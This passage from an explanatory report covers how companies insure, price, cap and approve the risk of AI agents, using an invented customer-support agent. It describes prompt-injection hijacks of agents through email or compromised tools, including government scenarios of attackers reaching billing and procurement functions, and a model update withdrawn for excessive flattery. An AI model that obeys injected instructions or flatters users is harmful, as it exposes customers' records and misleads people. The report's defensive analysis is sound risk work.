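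It would be hard to determine whether a cyber policy covers a hijack of the support agent. These policies commonly cover unauthorised access to a computer system, but here the attacker only sent an email, and the agent opened the record with its own valid permissions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access, though it expects many such cases to remain cyber claims. A record sent to the wrong customer by mistake is even harder to fit under this cover, because there was no attack. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) describes insurers revisiting definitions of a hack that took them years to settle.

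Other insurers are removing the doubt by excluding AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts wording for American insurers. The definition includes any trained system that can "create content or responses", which covers an agent that writes replies. Several insurers have also filed their own exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms.

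A smaller group of insurers now covers AI explicitly. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy, announced in November, for businesses whose agents act on their behalf. Rosanes says it is meant for cases that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out (*Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The largest limits for AI policies were about $50 million in mid-2026, which is ample for the support company. Trout and colleagues call these products expensive, scarce and often narrow.

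Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where an insurer had taken a visible position on a threat, it claimed to cover the threat in just over half of cases, excluded it in a fifth, and neither explicitly covered nor excluded it in about a quarter. The study used public materials, including advertising, so the share of threats that policies would cover in practice is probably lower.

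The available insurance also doesn't match the most common problems. A companion study of 3,054 public incidents found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, yet seven products cover drift. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. No product expressly covers employees' unapproved use of AI, and several exclude it.

Leung and colleagues advise companies to have their existing insurance policies reworded to make clear whether they cover AI losses. The support company should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers a hijack of the agent by email, a mistake with no attacker involved, and a fault in the underlying model.

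### Who pays when the model is at fault

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the models that agents are built on, because one failure could affect thousands of policyholders. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damages, the further losses that follow from a failure. A company could therefore find that neither its insurer nor its vendor pays for a model failure.

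Vendors do accept some liability. Leung and colleagues cite terms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud that indemnify customers, mainly against intellectual property claims over a model's output. Vendors keep these indemnities narrow because they can't control how each customer uses the model. Such an indemnity might help if an agent's reply copied protected text, but would do little if the reply disclosed another customer's address.

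An exclusion for model failures is also hard to apply. If the support agent sends the wrong record, the cause might be the model, the company's instructions or the software that looks up customers. Trout and colleagues warn that without detailed logs, the exclusion makes the contract clearer but leaves it uncertain whether a particular claim is covered. The company therefore has its own reason to keep logs of what the agent read and did.

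### Conditions and certificates

Insurance can weaken a company's reasons to pay for controls, a problem called moral hazard. Without insurance, the filter prevents $420,000 of expected loss a year. With the invented policy, the company bears only about $182,000 of each hijack, so the filter saves it about $146,000, which is still more than the filter's $60,000 price. But reviewing every reply instead of using the filter would save the company $164,000 and cost $167,000, so an insured company would stop reviewing unless the insurer rewarded it for continuing.

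Insurers can respond by tying the premium or the payout to controls. Xu and colleagues propose a contract that excludes losses from prompt injection unless the company followed specified controls on what the agent reads. Under this contract, the support company would lose its cover for hijacks if its filter lapsed.

Certificates are one way to show that controls exist. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, maintains a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and offers insurance linked to it. AIUC argues that insurance can improve AI vendors' practices faster than regulation can (Fortune, 2025). LRQA, a certification business that works with AIUC, says that certified companies undergo an audit and thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice-software company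 ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy this way. The policy covers what ElevenLabs' voice agents do for the customers who deploy them.

AIUC-1 requires agents to reach set scores in tests. Trout and colleagues note that the international standard ISO 42001 and NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk set no such benchmarks. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which they disclose. AIUC also accredits the auditors, so the certificate depends heavily on AIUC's own judgement.

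Nobody has published evidence that certified agents cause smaller losses. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history detailed enough to test this for any of the AI policies they studied, and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. A buyer should ask for the test results behind a certificate, including which attacks succeeded, instead of relying on the certificate alone.

### Pricing one task at a time

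Xu and colleagues propose pricing this risk in much smaller units. They would insure each monitored task that an agent performs in a defined role for one customer, the business that uses the agent. The role fixes the type of work and the agent's permissions, so the insurer can compare logs. They conclude that insurers can't use this method to price an agent that is free to do anything, because such an agent has no comparable history. The support agent would qualify, with each email as one task.

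The method turns a log of the agent's actions into a claimable loss in five steps:

1. Software sorts the actions into classes, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting.
2. It scores each action for irreversibility, blast radius, uncertainty, timing, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads scores zero.
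3. It combines the scores into one risk score for the task, made up of 60 per cent of the average over all actions and 40 per cent of the average over the worst fifth.
4. It converts the risk score into a probability of loss, using a curve with two parameters that the insurer fits to each kind of work.
5. It applies the terms of the contract to the likely cost.

The last step uses this formula:

**claimable loss = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)**

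Here *p* is the probability of a loss, *v* is the strength of the evidence that the agent caused it, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. *S* is the cost of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. The premium is then:

**premium = (1 + θ) × expected claimable loss + λ × CVaR95**

CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The insurer chooses θ, a margin on the expected loss, and λ, which sets how much it charges for rare large losses.

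In one worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate a 22 per cent probability of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324.

The example doesn't follow the method's formula. The worst fifth of the ten actions is two actions, whose scores average 0.351, but the calculation uses 0.621, the score of the single worst action. The correct average gives a probability of about 13 per cent and an expected loss of about $3,800. That probability is below the example's alert threshold of 15 per cent, so the database change would have gone ahead without a review.

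That outcome shows the weakness of a threshold based on probability alone. An engineer's review costs $80 in the study, so it would pay for itself if it prevented just 3 per cent of the expected loss. The main rule that Xu and colleagues propose does consider costs. It requires intervention when the expected reduction in claims is at least as large as the extra cost, much like the rule for reviewing a single reply. But claims make up only about 65 per cent of the average cost of a hijack under the invented policy, so the support company should apply the rule to its whole loss.

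The support company's insurer would also have to refit the curve. With the default parameters, even a read-only task has a 4.7 per cent probability of loss, which would mean over 23,000 losses a year from 500,000 emails. Refitting requires examples of losses, and one company with a hijack every five years would provide very few.

### How well the method works

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for each product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while their method missed by $569. Much of that improvement comes from the design of the simulation, which generated each task's risk features from its true probability of failure plus some noise, so the method received a close approximation of the answer.

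Real logs were far less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls had an AUC of only 0.676. The study predicted whether the coding task failed, but a failed task doesn't necessarily cause a loss that anyone could claim for.

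The researchers then used 1,000 real coding logs to test when to intervene. Their rule reduced CVaR95 by 72 per cent, to about $3,100, with 18.8 per cent of tasks reviewed. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but called for review of 51.3 per cent of tasks. Stopping every deletion, database action and financial action meant intervening in 25.7 per cent of tasks and left CVaR95 at about $5,000. More accurate prices alone did not change CVaR95.

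The test used real agent actions but estimated losses. Xu and colleagues assigned each log a type of customer and calculated its loss from scenarios based partly on public incidents, because no suitable insurance claims exist. They also assumed a figure for how much of a loss an intervention prevents. If real reviewers missed as many dangerous actions as Anthropic's testers did, the reduction would be much smaller. The result is therefore better evidence for how the rules rank than for the 72 per cent figure.

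A second expert reviewed 300 proposed labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54 per cent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. This supports the general direction of the labels but not the dollar amounts.

The study also simulated whether an insurer's premiums would cover its claims and expenses for one period, without other capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves). With λ at 0.3, premiums were sufficient in 23.8 per cent of simulations, compared with 1.7 per cent for a pricing formula without the charge for large losses. With λ at 1, the figures were 79.8 and 4.5 per cent. Higher charges drive buyers away, and with λ at 0.3 only 14.8 per cent of potential customers bought cover. These figures aren't forecasts, because real insurers have capital and reinsurance, but they show that an insurer can know each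 customer's average risk and still charge too little to cover bad years.

### Why careful companies leave a shared pool

An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones has to charge them the same. Suppose its customers are identical except that half have the support company's filter and half have no filter. Under the invented policy, the expected payout is $68,500 a year for a company with the filter and $343,000 for one without. To cover its payouts, the insurer would have to charge every company at least $206,000, three times what it expects to pay one with the filter. The companies with the filter would leave, and the price for the rest would rise to at least $343,000.

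In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, a flat price led to adverse selection. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial users underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, and the price rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest.

An insurer can stop this by getting better information about each company it insures. Trout and colleagues recommend testing the insured agent repeatedly, because companies often answer questionnaires incorrectly and their agents change during the year. The insurer would learn more from detailed logs, but the support agent's logs contain customers' emails, which could then leak from the insurer too.

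### When one faulty update reaches everyone

Pooling makes insurance affordable. If an insurer used Xu and colleagues' formula to price a year of the invented policy on its own, with a θ of 5 per cent and a λ of 0.3, the premium would be roughly $460,000. An insurer with 1,000 similar customers can charge far less if their hijacks are independent. The expected payout per customer would still be $68,500, but the standard deviation of the average payout would be about $13,000, so even in a bad year the average payout would usually be less than the $110,000 premium.

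A shared fault removes that advantage. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a faulty model update exposes all 1,000 companies to the same attack, and each suffers one extra hijack. This risk adds only about $3,400 to the average yearly cost per customer. But if the attack happens, the insurer faces about $343 million in extra claims, after collecting $110 million in premiums.

Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem, because claims from the faulty update grow as fast as premiums. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

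**q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²**

Here *q* is the chance of the shared fault, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims with and without it. In the example, the standard deviation never falls below about $34,000 per customer. Without the shared fault, it would fall to about $4,000 with 10,000 customers and keep falling as the number of customers grew.

The conditions for such an event exist. Trout and colleagues report that three model developers supply over 80 per cent of the business market. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had become too flattering. The update didn't cause a major insured loss, but it reached many users at once. A failure of every agent at once is less likely because developers offer several families of models and many companies that build agents keep a second supplier ready. A second supplier helps most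 when a model stops working. If a model keeps working but becomes easier to hijack, the company may not notice in time to switch.

Leung and colleagues consider losses from a shared fault the only truly new insurability problem they examined, and found no product that covers such losses across many policyholders. Insurers can set a separate limit for these losses, exclude them or buy reinsurance. Companies in the same industry could form a mutual pool, but a single fault could still affect every member if they all used the same model. A government could also cover losses above a threshold, as the United States does for terrorism. Leung and colleagues expect government cover to come last, because no large AI failure has yet created the political pressure for it.

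The support company should check whether its policy limits or excludes losses from a shared fault. If it does, the company has to count those losses in full when it calculates its residual risk.

### Harm that a payout doesn't repair

Insurance pays after a loss. A liability policy may compensate customers who bring a successful claim, but it can't make a disclosed address private again. Customers who never learn of the leak, or can't prove how it harmed them, may receive nothing.

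The invented policy shows that insurance can reduce the company's losses without protecting its customers. With the filter alone, the company has about a 1 per cent chance each year of a hijack that costs it more than $2 million. Adding the policy lowers that chance to about 0.2 per cent, not counting the premium, provided the policy doesn't exclude the cause of the loss. The agent would still be hijacked once every five years on average, and just as many customers would have their records exposed.

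## Setting a threshold and accepting the remaining risk

Someone has to decide whether the support company can accept the risk that remains after controls and insurance. The decision is easier to defend if the company's leaders set a limit on that risk before they see the estimate of it, because people who already want the agent tend to find any estimate acceptable.

### Turning an appetite into a measurable limit

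NIST's guide to estimating cybersecurity risk gives an imaginary example of a healthcare provider whose board has a low appetite for exposures that result from weak access controls. The matching risk tolerance is that every critical application must require more than one proof of identity. Managers can count the applications that fail this requirement, which is easier than agreeing on whether an exposure is "low".

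The support company's leaders might start from an equally broad statement. They want to use agents to cut costs, but not at the risk of a loss that would force the company to cancel its investment plans. The finance department works out that a loss above $2 million would do that. The leaders decide that they can live with a 2 per cent yearly chance of such a loss from all their agents together, or about one in 50 years. They expect to run ten agents with similar risks, so each gets a tenth of the total:

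**a chance of no more than 0.2 per cent a year of a hijack that costs over $2 million, before any insurance pays**

Dividing the total matters because, as NIST's guide notes, the combined risk of several systems can be too great. If the leaders gave each of the ten agents a 2 per cent limit, every agent could meet its limit while the company's combined risk was about 18 per cent.

In the example, 5 per cent of hijacks cost more than $2 million, so the limit allows 0.04 hijacks a year, or one every 25 years. The company can compare that figure with its estimates of how many hijacks each set of controls lets through.

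### Three rules applied to the same agent

The table gives the example's figures for four sets of controls, assuming the layers fail independently. In selective review, staff check the riskiest tenth of replies. Net value is the $2 million saving minus the cost of the controls and the expected loss from hijacks, with no charge for rare large losses.

| Controls | Yearly cost | Expected yearly loss | Yearly chance of a hijack above $2 million | Net value |
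|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $525,000 | 4.9% | $1,475,000 |
| Filter | $60,000 | $105,000 | 1.0% | $1,835,000 |
| Filter and selective review | $77,000 | $31,500 | 0.3% | $1,892,000 |
| Filter and full review | $227,000 | $10,500 | 0.1% | $1,763,000 |

The simplest rule is to approve any deployment with a positive expected value. All four options pass, even the agent with no controls, so the rule is useful only if the company also picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the filter with selective review. This approach suits a company that could easily absorb a $10 million loss.

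A cap on the chance of a large loss gives a different answer, because only the filter with full review meets the 0.2 per cent limit. A cap protects the company from ruin and is easy to check, but it is crude. It treats a loss of $2.1 million the same as a loss of $200 million, and the limit does not depend on how much the agent saves each year.

British law on workplace safety uses a third rule, under which employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The main precedent is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE),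 which enforces the law, describes this as a bias on the side of safety.

Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) explain in *ALARP* that the bias conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports a safety improvement only if its benefits at least equal its cost. Some regulators, however, interpret ALARP in a way that can require an improvement that costs substantially more than it is worth.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a ratio. If the cost of a measure divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor", the employer can leave the measure out. The factor rises with the risk, but HSE has no formula for it. One rule of thumb, from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, is a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

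Moving from selective to full review costs the support company $150,000 a year and prevents $21,000 of expected loss, so the cost is about 7 times the benefit. The company could refuse full review if the threshold for refusal were a factor of 2 or 3, but not if it were 10.

The result also depends on the starting point. HSE normally compares each option with the present situation, then expects the employer to choose the one that leaves the least risk without a grossly disproportionate cost. If the company has only the filter, full review costs $167,000 and prevents $94,500 of loss, a ratio of 1.8, so the company would have to adopt it even at a factor of 2. For an installation that doesn't exist yet, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. Either the filter or the filter with selective review could qualify. At a factor of 2 or 3, the company would have to adopt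 full review if it started from the filter alone, but not if it started from the filter with selective review.

ALARP is only an analogy here, because the law covers health and safety rather than a company's finances. A company has little reason to spend $7 to save $1 of its own money, except to avoid a loss it couldn't survive. Spending more than the expected saving makes more sense when other people bear the risk. HSE also says that cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for leaving a measure out and can't undermine established good practice. If giving each agent its own account becomes standard practice, a company following this principle couldn't use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid it.

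### What the cap costs

The cap forces the support company to replace selective review with full review. Full review costs $150,000 more a year and reduces expected loss by $21,000, so the cap costs the company a net $129,000 a year.

The leaders can judge whether that is reasonable by calculating how much the company pays to prevent each large loss. Full review prevents 0.04 more hijacks a year than selective review does. Since one hijack in 20 costs over $2 million, full review prevents one additional loss of that size every 500 years. At $129,000 a year, the company pays about $65 million for each of these losses it prevents, on top of the $6 million that such a loss costs on average. That could be worth paying if the loss would destroy a company worth $65 million, but it is far too much for a company that could borrow $6 million and continue operating.

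The cost of the cap also depends on which options the company considers. Staff could review more than a tenth of replies but fewer than all of them. If the hijacks outside the riskiest tenth are spread evenly, reviewing 55 per cent of replies would just meet the cap, with no margin for error. The cap would then cost about $65,000 a year, half as much as before.

Insurance would be another cheap way to meet a cap on the company's own losses. With selective review and the invented policy, the chance of a hijack that costs the company more than $2 million is about 0.06 per cent a year. Even if the insurer charged the same $110,000, the premium would exceed average payouts by only about $89,000 a year. The example's cap applies before insurance because a payout doesn't protect customers, but a company that cares only about its own solvency could sensibly apply the cap after insurance.

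According to NIST's guide, when controls and insurance can't bring a risk within the tolerance, the people responsible for the system may ask more senior managers to revisit the tolerance. If the managers don't change it enough, the risk has to be avoided. The $129,000 figure helps the managers decide because it shows how much their tolerance costs. But a tolerance that rises whenever it becomes expensive has no effect, so they should raise it only for a reason that would apply to every agent, such as a mistake about how large a loss the company can absorb.

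### When full review isn't enough

To meet the cap, reviewers have to catch at least 80 per cent of the hijacks that pass the filter. The example uses a catch rate of 90 per cent. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the most informative display caught 76 per cent. At that rate, the yearly chance of a large loss would be slightly above the cap.

The risk is higher if the filter and the reviewers tend to miss the same hijacks. With complete overlap, 0.1 hijacks a year would get past both, and the chance of one costing over $2 million would be 0.5 per cent. Even full review would then leave the risk above the cap. Staff would already be reading every reply, so the company couldn't reduce the risk by adding more review and would have to limit what the agent can access.

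Suppose narrower access made every hijack cost a fifth as much. Only the 0.6 per cent of hijacks that would have cost more than $10 million would then cost more than $2 million. The filter alone would let through 0.2 hijacks a year, so the chance of one above $2 million would be about 0.1 per cent a year. The company would meet the cap without anyone reviewing replies, so the overlap between the filter and reviewers would no longer matter.

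With narrower access, the filter would cost $60,000 a year and the expected loss would be $21,000. The total is about $156,000 a year less than with the filter and full review, before counting the cost of restricting access. The company would therefore still prefer narrower access to full review if redesigning permissions and covering the work the agent could no longer do cost less than that amount.

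These results use the central estimate of one hijack a year without controls, but the plausible range runs from one in 30 years to nine a year. At nine a year, the filter with full review would give a 0.9 per cent chance of a large loss, and the filter with narrower access about 1 per cent. Only all three controls together would meet the cap. If attackers would succeed at most once every five years without controls, the filter alone would be enough. The leaders therefore have to say whether their limit applies to the best estimate or to a cautious one, and a better test of the agent could save more money than any of the controls.

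### Who may accept the risk

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which applies to US federal agencies, gives the decision to one person, the authorising official. The official reviews the evidence and either permits the system to operate or refuses. A representative may analyse the risk, but the official can't delegate the decision to accept it.

Before deciding, the official consults the organisation's senior risk officer or a "risk executive", which can be a committee. These advisers know how much risk the organisation tolerates and how its systems depend on one another. The official may also have to report the decision so that senior staff can see it alongside the organisation's other risks.

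This is a sensible division of work. A risk committee is well placed to notice that ten agents use the same model, which the owner of any one agent might not know. But if the committee as a whole accepts the risk, each member can assume somebody else checked the estimate.

Private companies can set up something similar. Clinton recommends an up-to-date register of risks and their ratings, along with an executive risk council, so that people with the authority to accept the new risk learn when a rating changes. Clinton warns that a register reviewed only once a quarter can't keep up with agents.

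Accountability is clearest when an employee is at the keyboard using an agent, because Clinton holds the employee responsible for the outcome. It is ambiguous when an agent uses someone's credentials in systems that person isn't watching. The support agent has its own account and no one at the keyboard, so the company has to name a person who is responsible for it.

The chief operating officer, or anyone else who answers for both the $2 million saving and the losses, has better reason to weigh them fairly than the head of customer support does. The head of customer support would be a poor choice to accept the risk because the saving would improve that department's budget, while fines and legal fees would probably come out of someone else's.

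### What the record should contain

Under NIST's framework, the authorising official's decision includes the conditions for operating the system, the date the permission ends and any advice from the risk executive. The system's owner then acknowledges the conditions and carries them out. If the official accepts a weakness instead of having it repaired, it stays in the assessment reports and the organisation continues to monitor it.

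A company needs a few more details to understand its decision a year later. The following record is for the support agent with the filter and narrower access.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | A named model version, its instructions and tools, and the records it can open |
| Benefit | $2 million a year, minus the value of any work the agent can no longer do |
| Best estimate | 0.2 hijacks a year, a $21,000 expected loss and a 0.1 per cent chance of a hijack above $2 million |
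| Cautious estimate | 1.8 hijacks a year and a 1 per cent chance of a hijack above $2 million |
| Limit | 0.2 per cent, applied to the best estimate |
| Alternative rejected | Full review, because it exceeds the limit if the layers fail together |
| Conditions | The filter stays on, and the database refuses requests outside the agent's permissions |
| Losses not counted | Ordinary mistakes and harm to customers that the company doesn't pay for |
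| Decision | Accepted by the chief operating officer for 12 months, with the risk committee's advice attached |

The record includes the cautious estimate, which is five times the limit, so the chief operating officer can't later claim not to have been told that the limit might be exceeded. The entry for uncounted losses is just as important, because without it a reader might think the $21,000 covered every loss.

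### Acceptable risk under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of that part of the EU AI Act, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It will require providers, broadly the companies that develop or market these systems, to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and adopt measures against them. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must then be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

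The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't say who judges whether a risk is acceptable. According to VDE, a German technical association, the provider makes this assessment in practice and may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. The provider also has to define metrics and probability thresholds before testing the system against them.

Article 9 differs from all three rules. A provider can't offset a risk to someone's rights with its own savings, as it could under a simple expected-value rule. It must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which doesn't mention cost. Read literally, this requirement is stricter than ALARP. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues for interpreting acceptable residual risk through ALARP and the legal principles of precaution and proportionality,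 which would let providers consider cost. Until courts or regulators settle the question, a provider would be unwise to leave out a feasible design change because of cost alone.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two start dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the National Law Review notes that the previous date for them was 2 August 2026.
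- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The rules generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that answers questions about parcels probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that decides which customers can pay in instalments might be, because that could amount to a credit assessment.

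### The Five Eyes advice and the case for bounded risk

In May 2026, government cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave much more cautious advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance with the other agencies, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It says that until security practices, tests and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

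The guidance includes a scenario much like the support agent, in which an organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation connects an outside scheduling component without properly checking its permissions. An attacker who compromises that component reaches the account functions, then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The damage spreads because the organisation granted broad access once, at start-up, and didn't separate its agents. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, so the scenario supports containing agents more than it supports keeping them out of customer support.

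Customer records are sensitive, so on a strict reading the support agent fails the agencies' test. If the company complied by giving the agent only the simplest 40 per cent of emails, and none of these required a customer's record, the agent would save $800,000 a year. The filter and selective review have a net value of $1,892,000, so following the advice would cost about $1.1 million a year. The company would recover that in avoided losses only if there were at least 36 hijacks a year without controls, four times the top of the estimated range. Ordinary templates would save $700,000, almost as much as the restricted agent, and the agencies advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work.

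On these figures, the advice is stricter than the company's own finances justify. The agencies were also writing for critical infrastructure and defence, where a failure can be far worse than a misdirected reply. An organisation can follow a rule based on the type of task without trusting an estimate of how often its agent will fail, which is an advantage when that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. But the guidance sets no numerical threshold for "low-risk", so organisations still need some way to judge what counts.

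Clinton takes the opposite view of caution, arguing that a security chief's job is to make the risk clear and bounded enough for the company to accept deliberately, because "waiting for zero risk means waiting forever". This doesn't fully answer the Five Eyes agencies, who don't ask for zero risk. Clinton's employer also profits when companies deploy agents, while the agencies bear none of the cost of a decision not to.

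The two sides disagree more about principle than about practice. Both want narrow permissions, human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and a rollout that expands as evidence comes in. For a personal agent that handles email and reads web search results, Clinton recommends letting it draft emails but requiring human review before it sends any outside the company. The support agent also reads text from strangers, so the same default would require human review of all its replies.

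Clinton would let the support company accept the risk of an agent that handles sensitive data inside strong limits, while the agencies would have it wait. A gradual rollout would let the company gather its own evidence. The agent could first answer general questions by itself and draft replies to account queries for staff to send. If it performed well in tests and its permission limits held, the company could then allow it to send some of those replies.

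### Harm to people outside the company

The company's estimates count harm to customers only when it costs the company money. By contrast, NIST's framework requires the authorising official to consider risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation, and HSE counts risks to the public as well as to employees.

The company can account for customers by adding a figure for the harm they suffer that it doesn't pay for. Full review prevents 0.04 more hijacks a year than selective review, at a net cost of $129,000, so it is worth buying if each hijack does customers an average of more than $3.2 million of uncompensated harm. Whether it does depends almost entirely on what the agent can access. Harm that large is very unlikely if the agent can open only one record at a time, but if it can open the records of 300,000 customers, an average of $11 each would be enough.

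An average can obscure severe harm to a few people. For most customers, a disclosed address is a nuisance, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner, it could be fatal. HSE's method deals with this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. The support company doesn't know which of its customers are in hiding, so it should assume that some are and stop the agent from including addresses in any reply.

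The company's wealth is a poor guide to how much protection outsiders deserve. A cap based on what the company can absorb would rise as the company grew richer, even though a leak would hurt each customer just as much. HSE avoids this problem by ignoring whether a particular employer can afford a safety measure. A company could likewise set a separate limit on harm to outsiders, such as a maximum number of customers whose records one hijack could expose.

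Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can also cause failures that no single organisation can control. For example, a customer's own agent might act on a mistake in the support agent's reply. The company can limit what its agent sends, but it can't accept the risk on the customer's behalf.

### Catastrophic harm

Money thresholds fail when the possible harm exceeds the company's value. Suppose another invented company, worth $20 million, has an agent that saves it $500,000 a year but has a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $1 million a year, twice the saving. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $20,000 a year and the agent appears to be worth $480,000 a year. The agent would also meet the support company's cap of 0.2 per cent, because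 its chance of causing the harm is 0.1 per cent.

A lower cap wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could show that the agent met it. By the rule of three, testers would need to run 3 million realistic tasks without a disaster to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. An estimate of a very small probability usually depends on assumptions, and the errors in those assumptions could easily be larger than the probability itself.

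Safety regulators deal with such cases by putting some risks outside the calculation. A draft of HSE's principles, published by UKOPA (2004), a British association of pipeline operators, describes an "unacceptable region" of risk. A firm has to rule out any activity in that region, whatever the cost, unless it can make the activity less risky. The test of gross disproportion doesn't apply there. NIST's guide gives a similar example, in which an organisation pursues innovation but won't sacrifice life, safety or compliance with the law for it.

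A chief operating officer has the authority to risk the company's money, but not the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. If an agent can reach equipment that could kill people, the company should remove that access or have independent safety systems block dangerous commands, even if it estimates that a death is unlikely.

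## Reopening the decision after deployment

In the example, the chief operating officer accepted the support agent's risk for 12 months. That acceptance applies to a particular model and a fixed set of tools, and is based on an estimate of 0.2 hijacks a year. Any of these could be out of date within weeks. The company needs to decide in advance which changes reopen the decision, and what the agent may do until someone makes a new one.

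### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date on the risk acceptance prompts a review of gradual changes that no single event would reveal, such as growing interest from attackers or reviewers paying less attention. It works only if the agent loses some freedom when the date passes without a new decision. Otherwise the acceptance stays in force whenever a busy executive doesn't review it. The support agent, for example, could go back to writing drafts for staff to approve.

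Twelve months is a long interval by the standards of AI developers. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. One limitation listed in its August 2026 edition is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A company with one tightly restricted agent can probably use a longer interval if sudden changes also trigger a review.

| Trigger | What the company checks again |
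|---|---|
| New model version | Attack tests, replayed customer mail and permission limits |
| New tool or permission | Blast radius, including combinations with existing tools |
| New data source | Who can write to it, and what sensitive data it holds |
| Incident or near miss | Estimates of frequency and cost, and old logs for similar cases |
| Breached limit or failed control | Whether to keep accepting the risk at all |

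To notice when a limit is breached, the company needs a number it can monitor. With the filter and narrower access in place, the cap on large losses allows about one hijack every three years, and the estimated rate is one every five. If nothing else changed, the agent would exceed the cap once hostile emails rose from 50 a year to more than about 80. The company can count the hostile emails its filter catches and correct for those it misses, so it could detect the rise before any customer's data leaked.

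A control can also be off without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers against bioweapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If the support company's filter failed the same way, hijacks would happen at five times the accepted rate. The company could detect the fault within a day by sending the filter a harmless test message daily and checking that the filter holds it back.

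Changes outside the agent are the hardest to catch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents start relying on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted account. Nobody gave the agent a new permission after launch, so an organisation that reopened the decision only when the agent's own settings changed would miss the growing danger.

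### The incident-response agent

Something similar happened at Anthropic, with a harmless result. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to do most of the work of organizing the response to a security incident, such as opening a channel, bringing in the right people and keeping notes. The agent could read production logs, which contained no personal data. It could also open the channel and run the process in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and draft a document for the review afterwards.

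Anthropic's security team put its usual four questions to the proposal and got reassuring answers:

- **Untrusted content:** none, because the logs and Slack messages were internal. An attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account.
- **Actions:** the agent could write new documents and messages, but it couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems.
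- **Blast radius:** the worst outcome the team could construct was that mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a channel that was already restricted.
- **Observability:** every action went to the security team's monitoring system, where anything unexpected should surface within minutes.

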